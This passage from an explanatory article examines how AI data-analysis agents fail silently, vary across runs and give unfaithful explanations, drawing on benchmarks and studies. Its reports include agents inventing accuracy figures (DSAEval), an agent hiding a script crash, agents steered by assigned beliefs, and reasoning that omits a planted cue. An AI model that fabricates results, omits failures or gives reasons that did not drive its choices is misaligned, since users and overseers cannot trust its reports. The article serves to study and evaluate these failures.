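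Suppose the retailer's till file has a column containing "sale" or "return". If the agent filters for "sales", RADAR can reject the filter because that value doesn't exist. If the agent doesn't filter out returns, every column and value in its query is still valid, so RADAR has nothing to reject. Zeros for closed weeks would pass for the same reason. A second limitation is that the checks Yan and colleagues describe in most detail apply to database queries, whereas a forecasting agent does much of its work in Python.

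Only the agent sees these errors, and it can then correct them. The user gets fewer missing results and fewer silent errors, but the silent errors' share of these failures rose from 83% with DS-STAR to 92% with RADAR. A manager who relied on missing results as a warning would have fewer warnings.

When Yan and colleagues removed the evidence that RADAR gathers at the start, silent errors rose to 409, slightly more than DS-STAR made. Removing the checks, feedback and repairs during the run instead raised them to 377. Most of the improvement therefore seems to need both parts, which makes sense because the checks depend on the evidence. Yan and colleagues audited their own system and its rival, so an independent count would be valuable.

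RADAR relies on fixed rules. Zhou and colleagues describe two other ways to verify an agent's steps. Some systems score each intermediate step, often with a trained model or a language-model reviewer. Others trace a failure back through the log to the step that caused it. Tracing is little help with a silent error until somebody notices that the answer is wrong.

### Identical mistakes in a clinical analysis

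Repeating a run won't expose a mistake that the agent makes every time. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) reports several such mistakes, found by researchers at University College London. They used a published study of 7,802 eyes treated for a form of macular degeneration at Moorfields Eye Hospital. The study's data and code were public, so they could compare the agent's results with the original ones.

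The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, used through the products Chat, Code and Cowork, of which Cowork is the most autonomous. In nine of the 27 runs, it only proposed research questions. In another nine, it received the study's aims, wrote an analysis plan and carried it out. In the remaining nine, it received a detailed plan to follow.

When the agent wrote its own plan, all six Chat and Code runs left the same 184 eyes out of one analysis, which included 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. The scripts used a strict inequality, such as "less than" where the original had "at most", and so excluded every eye exactly on the boundary. One of the three Cowork runs also left out 184 eyes. No error message appeared, and a user who compared three runs of Chat or of Code could easily have taken the matching results as a sign that they were correct.

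A good plan didn't guarantee good code. One of the two best plans left the number of injections out of the statistical model, but the script included it. The other plan treated vision as a number, but the script treated it as a set of categories and crashed. The agent then fixed the script and reported the new results without mentioning the crash. The least specific plan led to the right number of eyes and a nearly correct estimate.

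With the researchers' detailed plan, seven of the eight runs that finished no longer had the boundary error. But all eight included the number of injections, although the researchers had written in the plan that it should be excluded and why. The main estimate was a hazard ratio of 1.434, meaning that eyes that started five letters better on the sight chart reached good vision at a 43% higher rate. Four runs came very close to this figure, and the other four gave between 1.22 and 1.26. A reader who compared only the estimates would have accepted the four close runs, even though they also wrongly included the number of injections.

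One of these runs had another fault that made its model look better. It split the patients' follow-up into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, which raised concordance (how often a model ranks two cases in the right order) from 0.749 to 0.867. An automated search for the highest score would have selected this run. The run also reversed another finding, and its summary confidently described a "paradoxical" link between better starting vision and a shorter period of good vision.

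Some departures from the original analysis were harmless. Several runs reported the hazard ratio for each letter (1.075) instead of for every five letters. The researchers list this as a lapse in clinical judgement, but 1.075⁵ is about 1.44, so the result is the same in less convenient units. Later tests also showed that the original model violated one of its statistical assumptions, so agreement with it doesn't prove that an estimate is right.

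A clinician rated the written summaries of the 17 completed analyses. Eight were satisfactory on all three criteria, seven had a minor issue, and two had notable errors. One of these two contained the reversed finding, and the other contained a claim that one drug was better for an outcome on which the original study had found no difference.

These ratings covered the interpretation, not the code. The best-rated summary among the Chat runs with a self-written plan came from an analysis missing 184 eyes. The summaries mostly matched the logs, including where the analysis was wrong. The study tested one agent on one dataset that people had already cleaned, with three runs per condition, so it can't show how common each error is elsewhere.

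### Scoring whether an agent followed instructions

The researchers found the injection error by reading code line by line. *DARE-bench* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automatically tests whether agents follow a procedure. It has 6,300 tasks built from public Kaggle datasets, most of them for training models and the rest for testing. In the instruction-following tasks, the agent receives a detailed procedure for cleaning a table, training a model and making predictions. About a fifth of the training data contains deliberate faults, such as impossible values, which the agent must handle as instructed.

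Shu and colleagues run their own code for the same procedure with a fixed random seed, so an agent that follows every step should produce exactly the same predictions. The agent scores 1 if its predictions match and 0 otherwise.

This catches a skipped cleaning step even when the resulting predictions look reasonable. But it checks the procedure only through the result, so an agent could break an instruction without penalty if the predictions stayed the same. A score of zero could also mean either that the agent silently departed from the instructions or that its script never finished.

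With up to 15 turns per task, o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, matched the reference on about 77% of classification tasks and 67% of regression tasks. With three turns, it matched on 37% and 30%. Many of the failures under the three-turn limit were probably unfinished work, but even with explicit instructions and up to 15 turns, the model failed to match the reference on about 23% of classification tasks and 33% of regression tasks.

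The benchmark's forecasting tasks, which don't prescribe a procedure, are relevant to the retailer's promotion column. In one version, the agent has columns such as prices or weather for the forecast period. In the other, it has them for training but only dates and series names for the forecast period. Scores run from 0, for forecasts no better than a constant average, to 100, for perfect ones. The same model scored about 40 with the extra columns and 10 without them. The two versions also differ somewhat in data preparation, so the missing columns may not explain the whole drop.

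### Reports of results that no code produced

*DSAEval* describes agents that invented accuracy figures, chosen hyperparameters or model configurations that no successful run had produced. Their reports looked complete, which hid the failed runs. The researchers list this as one of four main types of failure but don't say how often it happened.

They count the shortcomings that language-model judges cited in 8,308 imperfect attempts by 13 models. Any attempt that scored below 10 out of 10 was considered imperfect, and a single attempt could have several shortcomings.

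| Shortcoming | All tasks | Time-series tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Missed part of the request | 52.1% | 51.9% |
| Misread a chart or result | 41.8% | 44.4% |
| Misunderstood the data | 39.2% | 37.7% |
| Poor method or statistical reasoning | 35.3% | 29.3% |
| Faulty training, validation or scoring | 19.5% | 16.8% |
| Wrong model structure or configuration | 3.1% | 1.2% |

Prediction and forecasting had the lowest average score of any task type, 6.03 out of 10. The judges rarely criticized the structure of the model. They criticized the agent's understanding of the request and the data much more often, which is consistent with the scope errors that RADAR couldn't catch.

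The percentages are reliable only if the judges' comments are. In one published example, an agent fitted an ARIMA model and reported an average error of 77%. The judge first wrote that the code hadn't produced the reported figures, then that the code had calculated them correctly. The forecasts were poor, but the comment leaves it unclear whether the agent invented anything.

*DSAEval* recommends checking that every figure in a report traces back to executed code. This check would catch an invented accuracy score, and a program could do much of it. It wouldn't have caught the 184 missing eyes, because the agent's code did produce the number 5,794.

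### Getting an agent to mention problems in the data

A silent error is less dangerous if the agent states the assumption behind it. Chen and Arifuzzaman built the benchmark DiscRun-Bench to measure how often agents do this. Its ten groups of tasks, including one on online retail, use raw data with hidden problems such as mixed units or incomplete coverage. The benchmark scores the prepared data separately from the caveats in the agent's written answer, so an agent can get credit for correct data and still fail for not mentioning that the data doesn't cover the whole period.

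The agents noticed some hazards far more often than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged a needed unit conversion in all 19 cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18 of 19. When a file didn't match the format described in its documentation, Sonnet missed the problem in 18 of 19 cases and Haiku in all 18. On the retail data, with no hint about the hazard, each model passed one of three runs. In each of the other two, it either prepared the data correctly or raised the caveat, but not both.

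Chen and Arifuzzaman then gave Haiku a more structured routine. Before starting, it wrote down the goals, the likely input files and the topics its answer should cover. After finishing, it checked the answer and could try again. The share of relevant hazards it mentioned rose from 0.74 to 0.90, and its average task score rose from 0.71 to 0.90.

The planning step accounted for 57% of the gain in task score, and the check and retry for only 6%. Much of the rest came from software that accepted answers in a slightly wrong format, so the score gain overstates how much the analysis improved. The improvement in caveats is more relevant here, although the benchmark finds them by searching for keywords and doesn't report false alarms. Even with the new routine, Haiku still missed about a quarter of the hazards that the prompt didn't name. Two weaker models gained nothing from the routine.

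The clinical study supports the same conclusion. None of the original runs tested whether the statistical model's assumptions held. When the researchers asked for diagnostic checks, the agent carried them out in 17 of 18 runs. Agents can evidently do some checks that they don't do unprompted, so it helps to include the checks in the instructions, though whoever writes the instructions has to know which ones to ask for.

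Zhou and colleagues note that current agents may pick one interpretation of an unclear column and treat it as fact in later steps. Agents also tend to guess what a vague request means instead of asking, and developers have no agreed rule for when an agent should stop and ask. The survey also reports that repairs learned on one dataset often don't transfer to another, and that researchers have no large shared collection of failed analyses and their corrections from which to build better checks.

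The retailer's agent could avoid some of this by putting its assumptions at the top of the page. The manager could confirm or correct "Promotions are known four weeks ahead" and "the shop was open in weeks 61 to 63" in a few seconds, without reading any code.

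## Same data, different choices: consistency across runs, models and prompts

A manager who can't read code can still ask the agent for the forecast again and compare the two answers. What she learns depends on what she changes between the requests.

| Property | What changes between runs | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Nothing | She sends the same request and file on Monday and Tuesday |
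| Robustness | Something that should not matter | She renames the promotion column "feature3" and keeps its description |
| Steerability | A stated belief or an assigned role | She adds that she is sure promotions drive sales |

Repeatability and robustness are desirable. Steerability is a fault only when the added statement contains no information about the shop. For example, if the user says that the shop closed for three weeks in March, the forecast should change.

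Repeat runs differ mainly because a language model usually picks each word at random from several likely ones. One early difference, such as whether the agent plots the sales before cleaning them, can lead to different code for the rest of the run. Fixing the random seed in that code produces the same trees each time the code runs, but the agent can still write different code the next time it does the task.

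Runs can agree and still be wrong, as when six runs in the clinical study left out the same 184 eyes. When runs disagree, the difference can matter for one decision and not for another. Suppose the agent chooses trees on Monday and forecasts 310, 295, 330 and 300 units for the next four weeks. On Tuesday it chooses smoothing and forecasts 305, 300, 325 and 305. Both forecasts add up to 1,235, so the manager orders the same stock. But the agent attributes Monday's forecast to promotions and Tuesday's to the yearly pattern. That difference matters if she is deciding whether to pay for more promotions, and the similar forecasts give her no reason to believe either explanation.

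### Repeated business questions

In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the repeatability of an agent that answers staff questions at a large online marketplace by querying the company's database. They asked 50 questions three times each, using two model configurations, Fast and Reasoning. The table shows how many questions fell into each group.

| Outcome over three runs | Fast | Reasoning |
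|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0 | 1 |
| Same interpretation, different values | 19 | 8 |
| Different tables or interpretation | 21 | 41 |
| Partial or no attempt | 10 | 0 |

The more capable configuration, Reasoning, changed its interpretation on 41 of the 50 questions, partly because it attempted more. The Fast configuration gave up early in 73% of its runs, while Reasoning never did, and an agent that gives up has fewer choices to vary. Reasoning also used all its allowed tool calls in 16% of runs, so some of the variation may come from unfinished searches.

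The count measures how often the agent took a different route, but not how far apart the answers were. Sometimes a different route barely changes the numerical answer. In one finance run, the agent used a table other than the company's official source and still came within about 0.3% of the expected revenue. However, it didn't split the change in revenue into the number of projects and the revenue per project, which the company's experts required as an explanation. The agent omitted the expected breakdown in 27 of 30 finance runs, so its answers were fairly consistent on this point but incomplete.

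### Preparing the same data three times

Zhang and Branson (2026), in *Neurodata Without Boredom*, measured how much data preparation varies between runs, using data from eight studies of brain activity in mice. For each study, they gave two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, the data, the published paper and its code. Each agent had to convert the data into a common format and then train a supplied model to predict the task or the animal's behaviour from its brain activity. Each agent did this three times per dataset.

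The eight datasets involved 206 decisions, such as which trials to drop and how wide to make the time bins. An evaluator graded every decision in all six runs on a five-step scale. For each agent, more than 20% of the decisions differed by at least one grade between its best and worst runs. About 5% differed by three grades, meaning one run matched the researchers' own solution and another was incorrect. Some of this variation may come from the grading, because in 10% of cases a second evaluator disagreed about whether a decision was acceptable.

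Variation in individual decisions accumulates over a pipeline. The first evaluator found fault with 159 of the 1,236 graded decisions, or 13%. Each dataset involved about 26 decisions, so if faults occurred independently, only about 3% of runs would have none. The true share is probably higher because faults cluster in the harder decisions. By a different measure, 11 of the 48 runs passed every automatic comparison with the researchers' solution.

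Those automatic comparisons were also imperfect. In one run, Claude Code used time bins so wide that they removed much of the detail in the brain activity, and the trained model scored higher than the reference. Someone choosing between repeat runs by score might have preferred that run.

Asking another agent to choose between conflicting runs is unreliable. When judging without a reference solution, Claude caught 28% of the faults and Codex caught 56%, and both raised more false alarms than correct ones. Newer models are better at the conversion itself. With a revised prompt, Opus 5 averaged 91% when graded by language models that had the reference solutions, but some of its runs still contained errors.

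### Two checks using shuffled data

Repeat runs show how consistent an agent's answers are, but not whether it would have given the same answer if the data had contained no pattern. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, tested both with GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets from published research, each paired with a yes-or-no question. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes).

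For each dataset, they ran the agent 100 times on the real data and 100 times on shuffled data. They shuffled each column separately, which keeps its values but breaks every relationship between columns, so an affirmative answer has no basis. In both sets of runs they also made one of five changes, with 20 runs for each:

- They added irrelevant columns.
- They replaced the column names with labels such as "feature1".
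- They swapped the column names around but left the descriptions in the accompanying file unchanged.
- They put a strong belief that the answer was yes before the question.
- They put a strong belief that the answer was no before the question.

The column changes test robustness, and the stated beliefs test steerability. Rewolinski and colleagues pool all five, arguing that none should sway an experienced analyst.

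The **Yes check** tests whether the average score on the real data is above 50 by more than chance would explain. It draws 100 scores at random from the 100 observed, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this 10,000 times and passes the dataset if fewer than about 5% of the averages are 50 or lower.

The **Overlap check** compares the scores on real data with those on shuffled data. It fits a smooth curve to each set, f_real and f_shuffled, and measures the area that lies under both:

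OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

The integral runs from 0 to 100. An OVL near 0 means that the agent responds very differently to real and shuffled data, and an OVL near 1 means that it responds to both in the same way. The dataset passes if OVL is below 0.2. An invented example with five bins instead of curves shows the calculation.

| Score | Real data | Shuffled data | Smaller share |
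|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 20–40 | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 40–60 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 60–80 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 80–100 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The smaller shares add up to 40%, so the overlap is 0.4 and the dataset fails, although the average score on real data is about 54.

| Subject of the question | Mean, shuffled | Mean, real | Overlap | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors' beauty and student ratings | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.000 | Both |
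| Tooth loss in humans and other primates | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.019 | Both |
| Skin tone and red cards in football | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.052 | Both |
| Nut-cracking by chimpanzees | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.069 | Both |
| Gender and mortgage approval | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.102 | Both |
| Student-teacher ratio and school results | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.280 | Yes check |
| Contests between groups of monkeys | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.540 | Neither |
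| Hurricane names and precautions | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.549 | Neither |
| Web page layout and dyslexia | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.681 | Neither |
| Children and extramarital affairs | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.746 | Neither |
| Children's reliance on the majority | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.842 | Neither |

For each of the 11 questions, at least one run answered yes, so a user who ran the agent once could have received a yes to any of them. Only five of those answers would have been supported by both checks.

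On the five questions where the agent failed both checks, it usually answered no, which may be correct. The checks can detect an unsupported yes, but they can't distinguish a sound no from a failure to find something that is there.

The results on the school dataset are harder to interpret. Rewolinski and colleagues describe this combination as a sign that the positive conclusion may not be grounded in the data. But the agent rarely answered yes on the shuffled data, where its average score was 17. Its scores on the real data varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20, and the low ones overlapped with the scores on shuffled data. The problem looks more like poor repeatability than a tendency to find patterns in noise.

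In some runs, the agent found patterns in noise. In one run on the shuffled data about affairs, it compared people with and without children and got p-values of 0.78 and 0.87. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real relationship, so these values give almost no evidence of one. The agent still scored the answer at 80. In other runs, it tried several tests and based its answer on the one with the lowest p-value.

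Differences between the five types of change explained only about 2.5% of the variation in scores across all the datasets, and less than 6% within any one dataset. Most of the variation was between runs with the same type of change, which suggests that poor repeatability was a bigger problem here than distraction by new names or stated beliefs. The experiment can't fully separate these two causes, because these 20 runs could still differ in details such as which names the researchers swapped.

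Rewolinski and colleagues also looked at where runs diverge. They used a different agent system and scored the similarity of runs with a language model. The runs were most similar in which variable they studied, less similar in which other variables they adjusted for and which statistical model they used, and least similar in their conclusions.

### How many runs, and whether the agent can predict them

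For eight of the 11 datasets, five to ten runs were enough to get the same classification as all 100 runs at least 95% of the time. The football data needed about 15. The school data matched less than half the time until about 50 runs, and the mortgage data didn't settle until about 100. Since the reference classification came from those same 100 runs, the mortgage result might change with another 100.

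Results from very few runs can look more certain than they are. If three runs all score above 50, every average drawn from them is also above 50, and the Yes check indicates overwhelming evidence. A manager who asks three times and gets similar answers can easily be overconfident for the same reason.

Asking an agent how stable its answer is takes less computation than repeating the analysis, but it was a poor substitute in a test by Rewolinski and colleagues. They had a second copy of the agent read each finished analysis, without running anything, and estimate how many of 100 reasonable repeats would score higher. They then compared the estimates with the scores of the other runs. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data. Most estimates fell between 30 and 70 whatever the analysis.

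Human analysts vary as well. The football question comes from an experiment in which 29 research teams analysed the same data. Three data scientists scored the teams' reports on the scale used for the agent, and 76% of the reports counted as a yes, compared with 86% of the agent's runs. The human scores were also more spread out. An unattended agent therefore isn't unusually erratic by this standard, but the retailer's manager sees only one run and can't tell from it how much the results vary.

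### Agents told what to find

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) studied hypothesis testing, whereas Bertran, Roth and Wu's experiments on reused validation sets concerned prediction. The study ran agents 4,946 times on three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. The agents used four language models. For each question, they all had to estimate the same quantity but could choose the variables, the statistical model and how to handle missing data.

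Each agent also had one of five roles. Three of these set its view of the hypothesis: neutral, probably false, or true. The other two came with instructions to search for the most favourable defensible analysis, and one of them added an order in capital letters to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then audited the full record of every run for faults such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity. About 67% of the runs passed. Even among the runs that passed, estimates for the television question ranged from negative to positive.

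Runs given the most confirmation-seeking role supported the hypothesis more often than runs given the most sceptical role, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. The audit narrowed the differences between roles but didn't remove them.

These figures mostly measure what happens when someone tells an agent to look for support. Results differed only modestly between the two roles that held opposite beliefs but were not told to seek support for them. If the retailer's manager mentions that she expects promotions to matter, her request is closer to those two roles, but asking for evidence that they do would make it closer to the confirmation-seeking ones.

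The audit caught many of the worst runs. It excluded 21% to 23% of runs in the neutral and belief-only roles, 53% in the confirmation-seeking role and 57% in its stronger version. But the auditor, Sonnet, was also one of the four models under test, and it excluded only 18% of Sonnet's runs, compared with 26% to 48% for the other models. Sonnet may have done better work, or it may have been lenient towards analyses like its own. In fewer than 1% of all runs, the agent's conclusion about a hypothesis contradicted its own estimate, and the auditor missed some of these.

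Bertran and colleagues reduced the variation by giving agents the written method of one human team from the football experiment. The new estimates clustered around that team's result, although the agents could depart from the method. The manager could likewise tell the agent how to treat the zeros and which error measure to use. That would make the runs more alike, but a mistake in her instructions would affect all of them.

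### A belief and a hundred attempts

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that agents can reach different conclusions solely because they were given different beliefs. The study covered four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, the researchers gave each agent a short paragraph stating one of two opposing beliefs. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not tell any agent to find a particular result.

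The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked in ten rounds. In each round, an agent fitted ten statistical models, and it could use all the earlier results to decide what to try next. At the end, it picked one of its 100 models to report. There were 20 agents for each belief on each question, and together they produced 160 reports.

On all four questions, agents with opposing beliefs reported different results. For immigration, Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 human research teams whose views were known from an earlier study. The gap between the two sides' average estimates was 0.020 for the agents and 0.028 for the human teams. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures across countries and survey years, which removes any real relationship, a gap of 0.008 remained.

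The log of all 100 models shows how the gap arose. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round, but their results diverged as they chose what to try next. Agents that favoured immigration were more likely to measure it by new arrivals, which tended to give positive results, while agents that opposed it more often counted all the immigrants living in a country, which tended to give negative ones. The final choice widened the gap, because the model an agent reported tended to suit its belief better than the average model from its last round.

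Two agents that saw almost the same negative estimate also interpreted it differently. The agent opposed to immigration took it as a consistent negative effect, while the one in favour attributed it to differences between countries and proposed a model to adjust for them. That adjustment is respectable statistical practice, so a reader who saw only the second agent's report would have had little reason to object.

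An agent using GPT-5.4 passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%) as free of major methodological errors, and Miao and colleagues based their comparisons on those. On a sample of 40 reports, at least two of three human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics passed 31 (78%), though the human reviewers often disagreed with one another. All the reviewers, including the GPT-5.4 agent, saw only a summary of each method, without the code or the 99 models that the analysis agent had left out. The pass rates therefore show that a biased selection can look sound in a summary, but not that the underlying code was correct.

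A belief had a large effect here but only a modest one in the study by Bertran and colleagues and in the sanity checks, most likely because the search here was longer. The belief had almost no effect in the first round, and its influence grew as the agents made more choices. Most of the other differences seem less important, because Miao and colleagues found similar gaps with Codex and when they fixed the quantity to estimate in advance. But nobody has tested the search-length explanation directly by running the same agents with short and long searches.

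### The m-value

A single report from such a search doesn't show how unusual its result is. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value to measure this. Unlike a p-value, which concerns new data analysed by the same method, the m-value describes how often other acceptable methods, applied to the same data, would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one.

Let t₀ be the reported result and T the result of an analysis drawn at random from the acceptable ones. Then

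m(t₀) = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}

The formula doubles the smaller tail, so unusually high and unusually low results count equally. If 15 of 1,000 acceptable analyses give a result at or below the reported one, m is 2 × 0.015, or 0.03.

Nobody can list every acceptable analysis, so Miao and colleagues estimate m with a procedure called the Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes roles with opposing beliefs and one neutral role.
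2. Agents in each role analyse the data many times, and the system logs every model they try.
3. A reviewing agent removes analyses with major errors.
4. The share of the remaining results at or beyond the reported one, in the smaller tail, is doubled to give m.

For the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 passed the review. This cost about $100. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of method created more uncertainty than the limited sample did.

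The large number of analyses makes the estimate look more precise than it is. If all 4,392 were independent, an m-value of 0.03 would have a standard error of about 0.004. But each run contributed about 73 analyses, and an agent's later models resemble its earlier ones. Even a correlation of 0.1 between analyses from the same run would nearly triple the standard error, to about 0.01. Miao and colleagues account for this correlation by resampling whole runs.

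Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. If people had chosen at random from the same set of methods as the agents, 5% of these analyses would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, and among the statistically significant results it was 40%. They take this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. The higher shares could also partly reflect different methods, because about 20% of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried.

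A low m-value is a reason to ask why an analysis differs from the rest, but the unusual analysis may be the better one. If most agents left out the same 184 eyes, an analysis that correctly included them would be the outlier. The m-value also depends on which agents and roles produced the comparison set, though for immigration the human results ranked in nearly the same order when the set was built with Codex.

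### Medical findings that mostly held

Some questions leave less room for choice. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026), an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol read 20 published studies based on a large American cancer registry and tried to reproduce their results from the data. It reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims. A number counted as reproduced if it was within 5% of the published value. Of the 420 claims the agent failed to reproduce, the researchers attributed 251 to missing or changed data and 48 to the agent's errors.

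They then gave two agents the papers' research questions and had each write its own reports. Of the 40 reports, 39 covered a comparable period, and none of these contradicted the original paper's central conclusion. The agreement is encouraging, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote half of the reports, also made the comparison. The agents may also have known the conclusions from training, since half of the papers are the most cited that met the study's criteria.

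In a harder test, six agent setups looked for reasonable changes of method that would alter a finding. At least one setup reported a major change for 55 (9.5%) of the 579 findings that the first agent had fully reproduced. A medical expert on the research team examined ten of the high-scoring cases. The expert found no consequential change under a defensible method in nine of them, and the tenth needs further review. In one rejected case, an agent had redefined bone cancer, which added 3,974 records and altered the patient group.

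These results differ from those of the immigration study, probably in part because many of the cancer papers report incidence and survival rates, which have standard definitions. They also show that an agent may call a method reasonable when it is not. An m-value based on unreasonable alternatives would make the published findings look more fragile than they are.

### What should carry over to forecasting

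In most of these experiments, agents tested hypotheses or answered questions about existing data. Zhang and Branson's agents trained a model to predict behaviour, but varied mainly in how they prepared the data. None of the experiments had an agent build a sales forecast.

The variation in data preparation should apply most directly to the retailer, because its zeros and returns require the same kind of decision on which the neuroscience agents varied. The agent's page of reasons should also vary, as the conclusions did, because both involve turning mixed evidence into a short statement.

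The steering effects probably won't be the same size for forecasting agents, because these agents can compare models by validation error. A hypothesis test has no such outside score to show which analysis is best. If the error is 60 units for trees and 45 for smoothing, the manager's belief in promotions doesn't change those errors. But a belief could still affect which models the agent tries, which weeks it tests them on and which error measure it uses. It could also decide a near tie, such as 11.6% against 12.0%. An agent that reads the test scores before choosing what to report, as Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 did, has even more room to favour the expected answer.

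The manager can check some of this by running the agent ten times in separate sessions and comparing the forecasts for each week. If the forecasts differ enough to change her order, she should find out which of the agent's choices caused the difference before placing the order. She needs to compare the agent's explanations separately. If the agent credits promotions in eight of the ten runs, the sales data may support that claim, or the language model may tend to write it about shops regardless of the data.

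## What it means for an explanation to match what drove the result

Even if the agent credits promotions in eight runs out of ten, the manager can't tell whether promotions influenced the choice of model or the forecast. Suppose all eight reports include the sentence "We chose boosted trees because promotions drive sales." A reader could draw four claims from it, and each needs a different check.

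| Claim | Check | In the retailer's run |
|---|---|---|
| The agent compared models and chose the trees | Read the trace log | True: the validation error was 45 for the trees and 46 for smoothing |
| Promotions led the agent to choose the trees | Change what the agent knows about promotions and see whether it still chooses trees | Doubtful: the log shows a choice by lowest error |
| Promotion data makes the forecasts more accurate | Remove the promotion column, retrain and compare the errors | Unknown: the agent never did this |
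| The fitted trees use promotions in their forecasts | Measure how much the column moves the forecasts | Unknown: the agent never did this |

The claim about the agent's reasons could be partly true, because the agent may have shortlisted tree-based models when it saw a promotion column in the file.

A fitted model can use a column that the pipeline doesn't need. If the shop cuts the price during every promotion, the trees may rely mostly on the promotion column. But if someone removes that column and retrains the trees, they can use the price instead, and the error stays the same. The pipeline can also need a column that the fitted model never uses. For example, the agent might use the promotion column to remove last year's promotional peaks from the data, then drop it before training. The forecasts would be worse if the agent didn't have that column.

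### Plausible, faithful and load-bearing reasons

A reason is plausible if a competent reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is true. It is faithful if it names what led the agent to its choice. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, quote an earlier definition of a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". *How good is my story?* (2024), which evaluates written explanations of predictions, treats plausibility and faithfulness as separate criteria. A reader can judge plausibility from the explanation alone, but faithfulness depends on how the agent made its choice.

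A reason is load-bearing if removing the thing it names from the pipeline lowers performance. Suppose removing the promotion column raises the boosted trees' error from 41 units to 55, so promotions clearly matter to the forecast. Suppose also that the agent still chooses boosted trees when the file has no promotion column, and again for tables of electricity use and hospital admissions, with a new reason each time. The reason in the retailer's report is then load-bearing but not faithful, because the agent would have picked trees for any table.

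This matters if the manager uses the reason to predict the agent's next choice. She might expect it to pick a simpler model for a product with one year of sales and no promotions, but it would pick trees again.

An explanation can also be faithful to the agent's reasoning without identifying what drove the result. The agent may choose trees because it expects promotions to matter, but the promotions column may then add nothing to the forecast. The manager can learn from that explanation why the agent chose trees, but not how to improve the forecast.

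### The argument that written reasons make agents transparent

Developers often present written reasons as a form of transparency. Zhao and colleagues, for example, describe TimeSeriesScientist as a white-box system because it explains its choices. Some researchers also treat chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer, as a way to interpret the model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found this in 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used such reasoning. The share was higher in medicine (16 of 42) and autonomous systems (17 of 27), although those samples are small.

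For a forecasting agent, the argument needs five premises:

1. The report describes the steps that the agent carried out.
2. The stated reasons are the ones that led to its choices.
3. The features and methods that the report credits are the ones that make the forecasts accurate.
4. The description of the fitted model matches what that model uses.
5. A reader can notice when any of this is false.

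If all five hold, a manager who reads the report knows why she got this forecast and when to distrust it.

Researchers have tested parts of this argument, mostly on tasks other than forecasting. Reports often describe the agent's steps accurately, as the summaries in the clinical study mostly did, but *DSAEval* found some with invented figures. Luo and colleagues showed with an automated auditor that faults are hard to notice from the text alone. Testing whether a credited feature improves the forecasts requires changing the pipeline and rerunning it. The experiments below test whether a language model's stated reasons led to its choices and whether its descriptions of fitted models and data are accurate.

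### Planting a cue

Researchers can't easily observe what leads a language model to an answer, so they plant a cause themselves:

1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer.
4. They check whether its reasoning mentions the cue.

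The faithfulness rate is the share of those switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the cue. To test the retailer's agent, someone could add a note to the file saying that last year's consultant used boosted trees. If the agent then switched from smoothing to trees but gave promotions as the reason, its explanation would be unfaithful. The beliefs assigned to Miao and colleagues' agents had a similar influence on the methods they reported.

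Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 and found that biasing features in a prompt, such as a suggested answer, changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* disputes how much follows from such results, but it also explains the logic of the test. If two prompts produce much the same reasoning but different answers, the reasoning can't be the only thing that determines the answer.

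In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. On a set of algebra problems, cutting the reasoning short changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school-level science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time, so the model mostly didn't need the written reasoning to reach its answer. Larger models tended to rely less on their written reasoning.

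### Rates in reasoning models

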